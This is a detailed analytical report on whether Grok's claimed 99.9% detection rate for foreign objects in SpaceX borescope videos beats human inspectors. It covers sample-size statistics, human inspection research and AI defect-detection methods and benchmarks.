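Showing that Grok finds 99.9% of objects takes about a hundred times as many objects as showing that it finds 90%. If Grok missed one, the test would need about 4,740 objects to support the same conclusion. If 1% of videos showed an object, collecting 2,995 objects from ordinary inspections would take about 300,000 videos. SpaceX could reach that number much sooner by planting chips, screws and scraps of cloth in clean tubes, with several in each tube if they were far enough apart to count separately.

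Showing that false alarms are rare takes a similar number of trials. The Department of Defense recommends at least 1,000 opportunities for a false alarm when an inspection has to keep the rate below 0.1%. Checking 1,000 clean places without a false alarm gives only about 63% confidence that the rate is that low, and 95% confidence would again take 2,995 places.

SpaceX may have measured 99.9% without running a test of this size. If Grok found 999 of 1,000 objects, it would score exactly 99.9%, and the result would show with 95% confidence that its true hit rate was at least 99.5%. At 99.5%, Grok would miss about one twelfth as many objects as people who find 94%. If people really do find 94%, 49 finds in a row would be enough to show with the same confidence that Grok does better.

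## Experiments on how well people find defects

In most experiments on visual inspection, people score well below 94%. *The Role of Visual Inspection in the 21st Century* (2017), by Judi See, Colin Drury and colleagues, draws on research since the early twentieth century and reports that inspectors typically get 20% to 30% of cases wrong. People do much better on very simple tasks, but they still make at least about one error in a thousand. Grok's 99.9% therefore matches people's best results on the easiest inspections.

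94% is high for a person, but people can reach it when the things they are looking for are easy to see and turn up often.

### Hit rates and false alarms

In the 1990s the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) tested twelve airline inspectors on a Boeing 737 that it kept for research. The FAA's *Visual Inspection Research Project Report on Benchmark Inspections* (1996) describes the ten tasks, which took each inspector two days. In one, they examined metal panels with 117 known cracks beside the rivets. In another, they checked 98 clips inside the top of the fuselage, 24 of which had cracks.

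See ran a larger test with 82 inspectors from American nuclear weapons sites, described in *Visual Inspection Reliability for Precision Manufactured Parts* (2015). The inspectors checked 140 parts for eight kinds of defect. The parts were small foil tabs, and the inspectors spent about a minute on each, according to See's progress report *Visual Inspection Reliability Study* (2014).

Radiologists do similar work when they read X-rays. *Human Factors of Encoded Ultrasonic Examinations in Nuclear Power Plants* (Sanquist and Harrison, 2021) uses research on radiologists to understand how people miss flaws in recorded ultrasound data. Reviewing this data is also similar to reviewing a borescope video, because the reviewer works from a recording that someone else may have made.

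| Task | People tested | Hit rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cracks beside rivets (FAA) | 12 airline inspectors | 46% on average, from 19% to 66% | 3% on average |
| Cracked clips in a fuselage (FAA) | 11 of the same inspectors | 70% on average, from 50% to 88% | 4% on average |
| Defects in foil tabs (See) | 82 weapons inspectors | 85% | 35% |
| Abnormal chest X-rays (Sanquist and Harrison, from a 1959 study) | Experienced radiologists | 70% | 2% |

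The 46% is partly due to the test being very hard. Many of the cracks were shorter than aircraft manufacturers expect inspectors to find. The FAA was more surprised that a few inspectors found the most obscure cracks than that most missed them.

The weapons inspectors had the highest hit rate, but they rejected more than a third of the good parts. That is unusual, since inspectors generally miss defects much more often than they raise false alarms. An inspector who rejects anything doubtful will find more defects but also scrap more good parts. SpaceX's inspectors could have reached 94% this way.

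Radiologists' error rate also depends heavily on which images are counted. Radiologists in the 1959 study missed 30% of abnormal X-rays, but Sanquist and Harrison cite a later estimate that errors occur in about 4% of all medical imaging studies. The two figures come from different decades, but they are compatible because most images radiologists read are normal.

### Tests with borescope images

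The closest experiment to SpaceX's task used pictures of jet engine blades. Aust, Pons and Mitrovic (2021), in *Evaluation of Influence Factors on the Visual Inspection Performance*, showed 137 images to 50 inspectors, engineers and assembly workers at an engine repair shop. Nineteen of the images were stills from borescope videos, and the rest were photographs of single blades under good light. Participants circled any defect with a mouse and took as long as they liked. They were right about 82.6% of the photographs and 63.8% of the borescope stills. The researchers knew of no earlier study that had measured performance on borescope inspections.

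The 63.8% is not directly comparable with SpaceX's 94%. It is an accuracy figure, so it counts wrongly rejected blades as errors, and these lowered it a lot. Participants knew that the researchers were recording their performance, and they saw far more defective blades than they would at work, which probably made them quick to reject. They also judged single frames, whereas someone watching a video can see how a mark changes as the camera moves, which helps to tell a dent from a reflection.

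Participants found some kinds of defect far more often than others. They found every nick in the edge of a blade, 95.5% of tears and 89% of curled tips, but only 19% of dents on the blade's surface, 11% of cracks, and 8% of blockages in the small holes that let cooling air through. In a separate comparison by severity, they correctly judged 72% of the mildest defects, 92.8% of the intermediate ones and 99% of the most severe.

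The same people could therefore get almost any score, depending on which defects the researchers chose. SpaceX's 94% falls between the results for intermediate and severe defects, which suggests that its inspectors were looking for fairly conspicuous objects.

Of these defects, blockages may be the most similar to foreign objects. Few participants found them, but those who did named them correctly 87.5% of the time. The researchers concluded that these people knew exactly what to look for. Several participants said a list of defects and sample pictures would have helped, and these might have helped some of those who missed the blockages.

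### Search and decision

Researchers divide an inspection into two stages. In the search, the inspector's eyes move over the surface, pausing several times a second, and take in detail only from a small area around each pause. When something looks unusual, the inspector has to make a decision about whether it is a defect or a harmless mark. To find a defect, a person has to succeed at both stages:

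hit rate = chance of noticing the defect × chance of judging it correctly once noticed

False alarms come from the decision stage, when an inspector notices a harmless mark and judges it a defect. See and colleagues report that a model built on these two stages fitted both hits and false alarms well in 10 of 11 data sets.

The FAA measured the stages separately by filming its inspectors as they examined the cracked panels. If an inspector stopped at a rivet and moved the torch or changed position for a better view, the analysts counted the crack there as noticed. On this measure, inspectors noticed only 44% to 69% of the cracks. The share of noticed cracks that they judged correctly varied even more. One inspector noticed 48% of the cracks and judged all of those correctly, so this inspector needed a better way of searching. Another noticed 49% but judged only 44% of those correctly, finding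 about 20% overall, and mainly needed to learn what a crack looks like.

With a hit rate of 94%, neither stage can fail often. If both were equally reliable, each would have to succeed about 97% of the time, since 0.97 × 0.97 is about 0.94.

Aust, Pons and Mitrovic tracked participants' eyes to see why they missed defects. Nineteen of the 50 participants missed the dent in one blade. Four of them never looked at it. Eight looked at it for less than about 0.6 seconds, which the researchers took to mean that they had not recognised it as unusual. The other seven looked at it for longer, and some returned to it several times, but decided that the blade was acceptable.

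The researchers compared recordings of four people looking at the same borescope still. All four looked at the damage for some time, but only the borescope inspector marked it. The other three also spent time on shiny reflections, which the borescope inspector ignored. From such recordings, the researchers concluded that people did worse on borescope images because they made poor decisions, not because they overlooked defects. The FAA found the opposite, that search was the bigger problem for most inspectors, but the tasks were very different. The FAA's inspectors had to check hundreds of rivets, while a borescope still shows a few blades, magnified and badly lit.

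A long borescope video of a tube probably combines both difficulties. The reviewer has a large surface to search, and a small chip may cross the screen in a second or two. Even if the reviewer notices the chip, it may look like a stain. Pausing and rewinding can help the reviewer tell which it is, but only if the reviewer noticed something.

People also tend to stop searching once they have found something. In an earlier eye-tracking study, *Assessment of the Effect of Cleanliness on the Visual Inspection* (Aust, Mitrovic and Pons, 2021), an inspector found the larger of two defects on a blade and moved on, while an engineer kept looking and found both. Stopping early makes sense if one defect is enough to reject the blade. It is more dangerous when a tube contains two metal chips, because a technician might remove one and miss the other, which would stay in the tube unless the repeat inspection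 caught it.

### Why people miss rare objects

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated it in 2005 by asking volunteers to search pictures for a target and varying how many of the pictures contained one. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half of the pictures contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025).

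Other researchers have since found the effect in searches of baggage X-rays, mammograms and moving displays. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026), it also affects trained radiologists and American airport screeners.

People are even more likely to miss very rare kinds of target. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analysed millions of searches by people playing a game about finding illegal items. Players found 92% of the items that appeared in more than 1% of searches but only 27% of those that appeared in fewer than 0.15%, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. The players were not professionals and missing an item had little consequence for them, but few other data sets are large enough to measure how people handle such rare items. A reviewer of rocket parts might see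 metal chips regularly but a forgotten cloth only once in a career, so they may not be looking for the cloth, even though it is much easier to see.

Researchers have several explanations for the effect, and more than one may be right:

- People stop searching sooner. If nearly every picture is clean, giving up early is nearly always the right choice, and it saves time. More than a third of the cancers that radiologists miss are in places they never looked at directly, according to *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance*.
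- People want stronger evidence before they report a target. This would explain why false alarms usually fall along with hits when targets become rare, a pattern that Cox (2026) describes in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*.
- Attention drifts. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared either 10% or 50% of the time, and their title gives the conclusion: *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*.
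- People respond "no target" out of habit. When experimenters let them correct their last answer, they catch some of these mistakes themselves.

Stopping early doesn't fully explain why people miss more targets when targets are rare. In *No stone unturned* (2026), people rotated virtual cubes on a screen to look for a letter T on one of the sides. They missed more of the Ts when only 10% of trials contained one, even though they spent as long on the trials without a T as they did when Ts were more common. This task is closer to borescope work than searching a still picture is, because a borescope inspector also has to move the probe to see every side. Inspectors may therefore miss more defects when defects are rare, even if they take enough time over each tube.

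People sometimes shift the other way, accepting increasingly doubtful things as targets when clear ones become rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combines earlier experiments to examine how such shifts depend on whether people learn if their answers were right. Inspectors often don't learn this, because an object they missed may never be found.

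The effect is hard to remove. Wolfe and colleagues later tried seven remedies, including making people answer more slowly. Only one increased the number of rare targets found, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. That remedy, short bursts in which targets were common and people learned whether they were right, also increased false alarms. The 2026 work on probe trials similarly mixed in planted targets and gave feedback on them. This helped, but mostly with the kind of target the researchers had planted. SpaceX could do the same by mixing old videos of known objects into its reviewers' normal work, but it would need to include cloths and caps as well as chips.

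### What the effect implies for the 94%

If SpaceX planted objects in half of its test tubes, objects were as common there as in the trials where Wolfe's volunteers missed 7% of them. SpaceX's inspectors missed a similar share, 6%, if 94% is a hit rate. They would probably miss more on ordinary footage, where objects are much rarer. If their misses rose in the same proportion as the volunteers' did, from 7% to 30%, they would miss about 26% of objects and find 74%.

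This is an illustration rather than a forecast, because professional inspectors know the hardware and have far more reason to be careful than volunteers do. But the effect also appears among professionals in other fields, so it probably affects SpaceX's inspectors to some degree. Grok would not have this problem if it reviewed each video separately, because the clean tubes it had already seen would not influence its next review. Its advantage in daily use could then be larger than the test showed.

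SpaceX may instead have calculated the 94% from ordinary inspections. That could also make people look better than they are, because SpaceX could count a miss only if something else revealed it, such as a later inspection or Grok reviewing the same video. A test weighted towards tiny or well-hidden objects would make people look worse.

### Fatigue and time pressure

Inspectors get worse at finding defects during long periods of continuous work. See and colleagues cite a recommended limit of two hours at a stretch. They also say that inspectors miss defects when they spend too little time on each item and raise false alarms when they spend too much.

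In *Evaluation of expert skills in refinery patrol inspection*, experts found more defects than novices did, but still only about 19% to 41%, compared with 50% to 90% in earlier studies. The researchers thought the two-minute time limit might have been too short. Participants also couldn't use hearing, smell or touch, as they could in a real refinery. People reviewing borescope video can't use these senses either.

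Tiredness may have contributed to a missed flaw at the Shearon Harris nuclear power plant in North Carolina. In 2012 analysts overlooked a sign of a flaw about a quarter of an inch long in recorded ultrasound data, and reviewers found it in the same data the next year. Sanquist and Harrison report that the analysts had worked long hours in a cramped, noisy space. An investigation for the plant found that the flaw was difficult to detect and that the company could have done little directly to prevent the miss, while the regulator's inspectors pointed to the working conditions. Both explanations could be right, since a tired analyst is most likely to miss signals that are hard to see.

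### Differences between inspectors

Inspectors differ so much that SpaceX's 94% could depend on whom it tested. In the FAA's test, the crack length at which an inspector found 90% of cracks was between 0.16 and 0.36 inches for eleven of the twelve inspectors, and 0.91 inches for the other. Inspectors who did well on the panels did not necessarily do well on the clips.

Good inspectors are hard to identify in advance. Ann Speed and colleagues at Sandia tested more than 1,000 airport screeners in seven studies and tried to predict their accuracy from eyesight, reasoning, spatial ability and other characteristics. See and colleagues report that no test or group of tests explained more than 4% of the variation in accuracy. Job experience doesn't reliably predict accuracy either. In the study of blade images, inspectors did clearly better than engineers only on the smallest defects, where they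 were right 80.2% of the time, compared with 61.6% for engineers.

People also judge the same item differently when they see it again. In *Assessment of Aircraft Engine Blade Inspection Performance Using Attribute Agreement Analysis*, Aust and Pons (2022) showed 50 people 26 photographs of blades twice, in random order. On average, participants gave the same answer both times for 82.5% of the blades. In the research that Sanquist and Harrison cite, three in ten of the radiologists' verdicts differed from a colleague's, and two in ten differed from the same radiologist's earlier verdict.

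Aust and Pons report an accuracy of 67.7%, but they counted a blade as correct only if the participant was right on both viewings. If each viewing counts separately, the results they list for each participant give an accuracy of about 76%.

Participants who gave consistent answers were not always accurate. One gave the same answer both times for every blade, but rejected 12 of the 18 sound ones. Another changed their answer on only one blade, but missed seven of the eight defective ones both times. Averaging their scores would give a poor idea of how either of them works.

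### What a second inspector adds

Suppose two inspectors each find 94% of objects, and technicians open a tube if either inspector flags it. If the two work independently, so that one missing an object does not make the other more likely to miss it, the chance that both miss it is:

0.06 × 0.06 = 0.0036, or 0.36%

Out of 1,000 objects, one inspector would miss 60, the pair would miss 3.6, and Grok, with a hit rate of 99.9%, would miss one. Three independent inspectors would miss about 0.2, fewer than Grok. Extra inspectors cost money and add false alarms. If each wrongly flagged 1% of clean tubes, two would together flag almost 2%.

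Real pairs do worse because some objects are hard for everyone. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 objects are easy, and each inspector finds 99% of them. The other 100 are hard, and each inspector finds only 49% of those. Each inspector's overall hit rate is still 94%, but the pair would miss:

900 × 0.01² + 100 × 0.51² ≈ 26 objects

That is about seven times as many as 3.6, and almost all of them are hard objects. Both inspectors miss these objects even if they never speak to each other. In general, if *m* is the average chance that one inspector misses an object, the share that both miss is *m*² plus the variance of that chance from object to object. A second inspector therefore helps less when the objects differ more in difficulty. In the study of blade images, people found only 8% of blocked cooling holes, so two people working independently would be expected to find about 15%.

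Two inspectors also share sources of error. If both watch the same video, neither can see what the camera missed. If they had the same training, they may misjudge an unfamiliar mark in the same way. A second inspector who knows the first one's verdict may simply accept it.

Repeated inspections added little protection at the Palisades nuclear power plant in Michigan, partly because inspectors relied on earlier conclusions. A crack in a tube at the top of the reactor grew over 12 years, and inspectors repeatedly missed it, although it was visible in the recorded data. According to Sanquist and Harrison, they thought that the signal came from the shape of the part and that a crack could not form there. They also compared each examination only with the one before it, so they did not see how much the signal had grown. The plant found a leak in 2018.

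Sanquist and Harrison recommend having two people read the data without seeing each other's conclusions until both have finished. One of the inspection companies whose staff they interviewed does this routinely. Having two people work together may not help. In Wolfe's experiments, pairs who searched together did not find more of the rare targets.

Companies may want to save time by asking for a second opinion only when the first inspector is unsure. See tested this with the weapons inspectors, who rated their confidence in each verdict. The full results showed that a second look at the doubtful parts was neither effective nor efficient, although her early impression was that it might improve accuracy. One likely reason is that an inspector who doesn't notice a defect has no cause to doubt the part, so nobody looks at it again.

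## How AI models find defects in images and video, and how well

SpaceX has not said how Grok reviews borescope video. Researchers and other manufacturers have published several AI methods for reviewing such video, and most follow the same basic steps. SpaceX could be using any of these methods or a combination.

### From video to verdict

Most inspection software examines a video one frame at a time. A ten-minute video at 30 frames a second has 18,000 frames. If the probe moves a centimetre a second, it travels only a third of a millimetre between frames, so the software can examine just one frame a second, or 600 in total.

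Skipping frames is risky when an object is visible only briefly. A chip behind a weld might be in view for half a second as the camera passes. At one frame a second, there is a 50% chance that none of the 600 frames shows it, in which case no model could find it. The software can reduce this risk by keeping more frames when the picture changes quickly.

The software then cuts each frame into small squares, called patches, and an encoder turns each patch into a list of numbers describing its edges, colours and textures. *Beyond Balanced Accuracy* (2026), a comparison of AI models for inspecting power lines from drones, gives typical settings for multimodal models. With these settings, the software divides a picture into at most 12 tiles of 448 by 448 pixels, and the model receives 256 tokens, or units of visual information, for each tile. Each token therefore covers an area of about 28 by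 28 pixels.

A small chip fills very little of such a patch. Suppose a borescope records frames of 1,280 by 720 pixels with a 90° field of view, and the camera faces a wall 50 mm away. The width of wall in the picture is:

2 × distance × tan(field of view / 2) = 2 × 50 × tan 45° = 100 mm

A metal chip 1 mm across is then about 13 pixels wide and covers about 160 of the frame's 921,600 pixels, or less than 0.02%. If the software shrinks the frame to fit a single tile, the chip is 4 or 5 pixels wide and fills less than 3% of a patch. With six tiles, three across and two down, the chip stays 13 pixels wide and fills almost a quarter of a patch. *A Hybrid Vision-Language Architecture for Automated Defect Reasoning and Report Generation* (2026) reports that many encoders shrink pictures to 224 or 336 pixels across, which is enough to make small defects disappear. At 224 pixels, the chip would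 be about 2 pixels wide.

Examining frames in more detail takes more computing power. Six tiles come to 1,536 tokens a frame, which is about 920,000 tokens for 600 frames and 28 million for all 18,000. One way to use fewer tokens is to examine the whole frame roughly and then enlarge only the parts that need a closer look. *Inspect Before You Decide* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces EVAD, a system that does this. A multimodal model first classifies the product from the whole picture and suggests up to three places to check. The system then examines up to 16 more views, zooming in on details or out to their surroundings, and the model classifies the product again using up to three of the most informative views. EVAD raised the model's accuracy at classifying products as defective or normal from 73.1% to 78.9% without further training.

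The software needs a standard to judge whether something is out of place. The simplest is a picture of a clean part. In *Are Foundation Models Ready for Industrial Defect Recognition?*, Baeuerle, Khanna and colleagues (2025) first tried aligning pictures of electronic parts with a reference picture and subtracting one from the other, pixel by pixel. This failed because defect-free parts also differed too much from the reference. Most current systems compare the encoded patches instead, since these change less when a lamp moves slightly or a part is a fraction of a millimetre wider. The standard can also be a written description of what belongs in the tube and what does not.

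Whole videos can serve as references too. *Anomalous Frame Detection by Grouping Frame Similarities between Two Videos* (2026) describes a method that compares the frames of two videos and picks out those with no good match. The researchers used it to find what expert maintenance workers do differently from the manual, but it might also work for comparing a new video of a tube with one of the same tube when it was clean.

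The model reports whether there is a defect and, preferably, where it is. *GenAU* (2026) describes a multimodal model that marks suspicious pixels, answers in words, and combines the two into a single score. A marked location shows the technician where to look and lets an engineer check whether the software flagged a chip or the reflection next to it.

### Combining frames and setting the alarm

Software can find an object far more reliably in a video than in a single frame, because the object usually appears in several frames. Suppose the software keeps five frames a second, or 3,000 in ten minutes, and a chip stays in view for one second. Suppose also that the model finds the chip in 80% of the frames that show it and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of clean frames.

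| Rule for flagging a tube | Chance of finding the chip | Clean tubes wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Any one frame raises an alarm | 99.97% | 95% |
| At least two of five successive frames raise an alarm | 99.3% | 1.2% |

If the model found the chip in 90% of frames, it would find it 99.95% of the time under the stricter rule. These figures assume that errors in different frames are independent, which is too optimistic. A reflection can look like a chip in every frame that shows it, and a chip in deep shadow may be hard to see in all five. Combining frames still helps with errors that affect only some frames, such as those caused by motion blur. The jet engine inspection tool from GE Aerospace and Waygate smooths its results over time, according to Aerospace Testing International.

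Someone also has to decide how high a score must be to raise an alarm, and that choice can greatly affect how many defects are found. In *Beyond CLIP*, Megahed and Chen (2026) tested several models on photographs of metal pans. One was CLIP, an older model that matches pictures with text. It gave nearly every defective pan a higher score than nearly every sound one, so a well-chosen threshold would have separated them almost perfectly. But the researchers had only ten pictures of each kind to set up the test, and their calibrated version of CLIP found just 28% of the defective pans.

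If a model gives a reliable probability that a tube contains an object, the best threshold depends on what each kind of mistake costs:

raise an alarm if probability > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

Megahed and Chen used a threshold of 50%, which treats a missed object and a false alarm as equally bad. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold falls to about 0.1%. The probability also has to reflect how rare objects or defects are. If half the pictures used to calibrate a model show a defect, a reading of 50% corresponds to a probability of only 1% on a production line where 1% of parts are defective.

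### Detectors trained on labelled faults

The most established design is a detector that learns from examples of faults. People draw a box around each fault in a large set of pictures and name its type, and training adjusts the model until its boxes match theirs. Most systems for finding damage on jet engine blades use a family of detectors called YOLO, according to *A lightweight vision-based framework for automated aero-engine blade damage inspection*. YOLO detectors find and classify the faults in a picture in a single pass, which makes them fast enough to check all 18,000 frames.

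Such a detector needs many examples of each fault, and a good factory produces few. GE Aerospace's engine inspection videos supplied thousands of pictures for the tool it developed with Waygate, and its experts helped label them, according to Foundry Management & Technology. Academic researchers often have far fewer pictures. *Collaborative Optimization of High-Resolution Representation and Miss-Sensitive Supervision for Aero-Engine Micro-Crack Detection* relies on 311 borescope pictures of defects from real inspections. Besides glare, it lists shadow, motion blur and machining marks as difficulties. Machining marks make fine cracks even harder to pick out, and shadow and motion blur would also affect a search for foreign objects.

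Examples of foreign objects would be easier for SpaceX to collect than examples of cracks. Realistic cracks are hard to make, but technicians could plant objects in clean tubes and use the footage to train and test the model. A few weeks of this might produce more labelled footage than years of ordinary inspections.

A detector is weakest on objects unlike those in its training pictures. One trained only on chips, screws and wire may miss even a conspicuous cloth like the one that blocked the Ariane engine. A detector can also mistake harmless features for debris. A burr, the thin sliver of metal that cutting leaves on an edge, looks much like a loose chip, and so does a drop of weld spatter. Spatter is a hazard if it could break off, but a single picture may not show whether it could. Training on many pictures of harmless burrs and weld marks reduces these false alarms, but the detector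 may then miss a real chip beside a weld.

A new camera can cause problems for a defect detector even when the tubes stay the same. *Non Destructive Testing* (2026) describes inspection instruments that carry the image through lenses, others that carry it through a bundle of optical fibres, and others that have an electronic sensor. Their pictures look different as a result. Even another camera of the same type may have a brighter lamp, which moves the glare. *Robust Online Aero-Engine Blade Defect Detection via Dual-Alignment Test-Time Adaptation* (Wang et al., 2026) states that most detectors for engine blades are built on the assumption that conditions stay much the same, and it presents a method that adjusts the detector while it is in use.

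### Anomaly detection

A system can also learn only what normal parts look like and flag whatever differs from them. PatchCore, a widely used method from 2022, starts by encoding patches from pictures of normal parts and storing the results in a memory bank. To inspect a new picture, it encodes each patch and finds the most similar one in the bank. In simplified form:

score of a patch = distance to the nearest normal patch in the bank

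score of the picture = highest score of any of its patches

One patch showing a chip can give the whole picture a high score, even if the other 999 patches show clean metal and closely match the bank. The patch scores also map where the picture looks unusual.

This design suits the search for foreign objects well, because a factory has plenty of footage of clean tubes and nobody has to predict what might get in. A cloth, a cap and a piece of oatmeal all look different from bare metal. *Human-Assisted Robotic Detection of Foreign Object Debris Inside Confined Spaces* (2022) applies a similar idea to ships' tanks, using a computer design model instead of pictures. A robot treats anything that deviates from the model as a foreign object. That includes wrongly installed parts and damaged walls, so a person still has to sort out what the robot finds.

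False alarms are the main problem. PatchCore rates a water drop, a stain or an unusually rough weld as abnormal as a chip if the bank contains nothing like it. Engineers can add pictures of harmless marks to the bank, but real chips that look similar will then score lower. Chips will also score lower if an inspector overlooked a similar one in the supposedly clean footage. A new camera or lamp can make every patch look slightly unusual, and engineers may then have to rebuild the bank.

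In *Unsupervised foreign object detection based on dual-energy absorptiometry in the food industry* (2021), Andriiashen, van Liere and colleagues came closest to measuring how well a system finds foreign objects in a factory. They X-rayed food from a conveyor belt and looked for fragments that absorbed X-rays differently from the food around them. About 60% of the samples contained foreign objects. The system correctly cleared 97% of the clean samples and was right on 95% of all samples. These figures imply that it caught about 94% of the samples with foreign objects (0.6 × 94% + 0.4 × 97% ≈ 95%). The match with the score SpaceX gave for people is a coincidence, because food under X-rays differs greatly from metal under a lamp.

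*Anomaly Detection for Industrial Applications, Its Challenges, Solutions, and Future Directions* (2025), a review, lists results from older systems. One identified faults in video of city sewer pipes with 90.2% accuracy, and another reached 87.8% on aerospace welds after training without any defective examples. Sewer video resembles borescope video in that a camera travels along a pipe, but sewers are much dirtier than rocket parts and their faults are usually far larger than a metal chip.

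### General multimodal models

Grok is the third type, a general multimodal model. It has already learned from huge numbers of pictures and texts what screws, rags and metal shavings look like, so it can be useful before anyone gives it a picture of the tube. It could recognise a cloth in a tube even if no cloth appeared in any inspection footage. An engineer can tell it in writing that the ripple of a weld is normal or that a certain filter belongs in the line. The model can also name what it finds and give reasons, which the other two types normally can't do.

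The wording of the instructions can greatly affect a model's accuracy. Megahed and Chen tested two recent models, Jev and Clef-Flash, on five manufacturing tasks. Instead of writing text, both models choose between answers that the user supplies and give a probability for each. The researchers gave them two pictures of normal items and two of defective ones, with a very general description of each group. An AI agent then rewrote the descriptions, tested each version on about 50 labelled pictures of each kind, and kept a new version only if it was clearly better. In the task of spotting missing staples on car pipes, the rewriting raised Clef-Flash's accuracy from 46% to 99%. In the final test, the model found all 50 defective assemblies and wrongly flagged one of the 50 good ones.

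More detailed descriptions of defects do not always help a model find them. Baeuerle and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to find defects in ultrasound images of electronic parts, then gave it detailed descriptions written with process engineers. Its score fell from 0.37 to 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives more weight to finding defects than to avoiding false alarms. Megahed and Chen probably avoided this problem by testing each description before adopting it. People writing instructions for Grok would have reason to do the same, since a description that is clear to an inspector may not work well for the model.

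Many faults are small, or specific to a material or process, and do not fit general descriptions well, according to the review *Prior Availability in Industrial Visual Sim-to-Real* (2026). A picture of a defect-free part can help in such cases. For *InspectorGPT*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained one version of a model to judge single pictures and another to compare each picture with a normal one. Accuracy at distinguishing defective and normal items rose from 65.8% to 73.9% with the comparison.

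A reference picture also helps with glare, because it may show the same reflection in the same place. EVAD compares each suspicious area with the matching area of a normal picture. In one test, Chen, Huang and colleagues compared a version of EVAD that used only evidence of defects with one that also used evidence that an area was normal. The first version corrected 8 false alarms but dismissed 2 real defects that the model had originally found. The second corrected 17 but dismissed 5. For rocket parts, correcting nine more false alarms might not justify missing three more defects.

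Fine-tuning, or further training on a particular task, can make a multimodal model better at some parts of inspection, but not always at deciding whether an item is defective. The model behind *InspectorGPT* was initially 70.5% accurate at this decision. Training it to reason step by step greatly improved its answers to other questions, such as what kind of defect a picture showed, but lowered this accuracy to 69.6%. The researchers reversed the drop by separately training a copy of the model to mark defective pixels and merging the two. After any training on company data, such as the training that Hong reported in August, SpaceX would therefore have to test how well Grok finds objects as well as how well it describes them.

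Multimodal models can also produce convincing reports that are wrong. *A Hybrid Vision-Language Architecture for Automated Defect Reasoning and Report Generation* lists errors including incorrect maintenance codes, misjudged urgency and references to procedures that don't exist. A technician who relied on such a report could respond badly even if the model had correctly detected the object.

Speed is not a serious obstacle. In four of Megahed and Chen's five tasks, Jev typically took 0.175 to 0.29 seconds per picture. At that rate, it would review 600 frames in two or three minutes, or 18,000 in 50 to 90 minutes, for no more than about two dollars. Grok's speed and cost may differ, and SpaceX could process many frames at once.

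SpaceX could also combine a fast detector with Grok. Chen, Huang and colleagues describe an existing system of this kind, EAGLE, in which a detector based on PatchCore marks suspicious areas and a multimodal model then judges them. In a tube, the detector could check every frame and pass a few dozen enlarged pictures to Grok, which could tell chips from stains. The system's hit rate would depend on both parts, because Grok could not find an object that the detector had failed to pass on.

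### Benchmark scores

MVTec AD, a public collection of pictures of normal and defective products released in 2019, was the standard test for several years, but it is now too easy to show which of the best systems is better. Researchers often rate anomaly detectors by the chance that a random defective picture gets a higher anomaly score than a random normal one. *InspectorGPT* reports 96.6% on this measure for AnomalyDINO, a newer method that compares patches of pictures and needs only a few normal ones, and 96.9% for its own defect-marking model. In 2025 Baeuerle and colleagues reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.99 out of 1 on five of the collection's materials, including carpet and wood, when given a simple instruction and one normal picture.

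*MMAD* (2024), a broader benchmark for multimodal models, has 39,672 multiple-choice questions about 8,366 pictures from MVTec AD and three other collections. The best models at the time averaged 74.9% across seven kinds of question, including what the object is and what might have caused a defect. For finding foreign objects, the relevant questions are whether a defect is present and, to a lesser extent, where it is.

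Chen, Huang and colleagues published the newest scores in November 2026. They gave each model one normal picture for comparison. The human scores come from the original benchmark.

| | Is there a defect? | Where is it? | Average of all seven kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 95.2% | 92.3% | 86.7% |
| Other people | 86.9% | 85.6% | 78.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83.4% | 63.3% | 78.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.1% | 67.2% | 81.2% |
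| EVAD (using Qwen3-VL-8B) | 78.9% | 71.6% | 81.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B alone | 73.1% | 60.3% | 74.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 70.0% | 62.3% | 75.8% |
| GPT-4o | 68.6% | 55.6% | 74.9% |

Neither this comparison nor the one in *InspectorGPT* includes Grok, and Grok 4.7 is newer than every commercial model in the table. The table therefore cannot show how well Grok would do on MMAD, let alone on SpaceX's tubes.

The scores also depend heavily on how researchers run the test. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly judged whether a defect was present 83.1% of the time in Chen, Huang and colleagues' test but only 71.1% in *InspectorGPT*, although both tests gave it a normal picture for comparison. The *InspectorGPT* test used only 80% of the benchmark, and the instructions and reference pictures may have differed too. This 12-point gap is nearly as large as the one between Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.5 in the table, so GPT-5.5's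 low score may be a poor measure of what it could do with better instructions.

*RobustMAD* (2026) instead criticises the benchmark for using multiple-choice questions, since nobody supplies a list of possible answers in a real inspection. The benchmark's pictures are also unlike borescope footage. Most studies of borescope images are about cracks and other damage to engine blades, not loose objects in tubes. There is still no standard public test for the job SpaceX gave Grok.

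### Why a system for one factory can do much better

Baeuerle and colleagues' ultrasound pictures provide the clearest evidence that general scores can mislead. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored at most 0.37 on them, while a conventional image classifier trained on the same kind of picture scored 0.82. The collection had only 263 pictures, 32 of them with defects, so a small amount of relevant training helped far more than the general abilities of a much larger model. The researchers suspected that Gemini had seen few pictures like these in training, and suggested fine-tuning it.

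A system for one factory also has a narrower task than MMAD, which covers 38 kinds of object, including supermarket goods, and counts errors of arrangement, such as a missing component, among its defects. Qwen3-VL-8B correctly judged whether an item was defective 86.9% of the time on the pictures from MVTec AD but only 60.3% on the supermarket goods. A model for inspecting tubes needs to learn how a limited number of tube designs look under one type of lamp and which marks their welds normally leave.

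SpaceX could also give Grok much more information than the models in the benchmark had, which was one normal picture and a single view to judge. It could provide many videos of clean tubes of the same design, a list of every part that belongs inside, and examples of debris from earlier inspections. It could also tell Grok which weld the camera was passing, so that Grok could compare that weld with the same one in other tubes.

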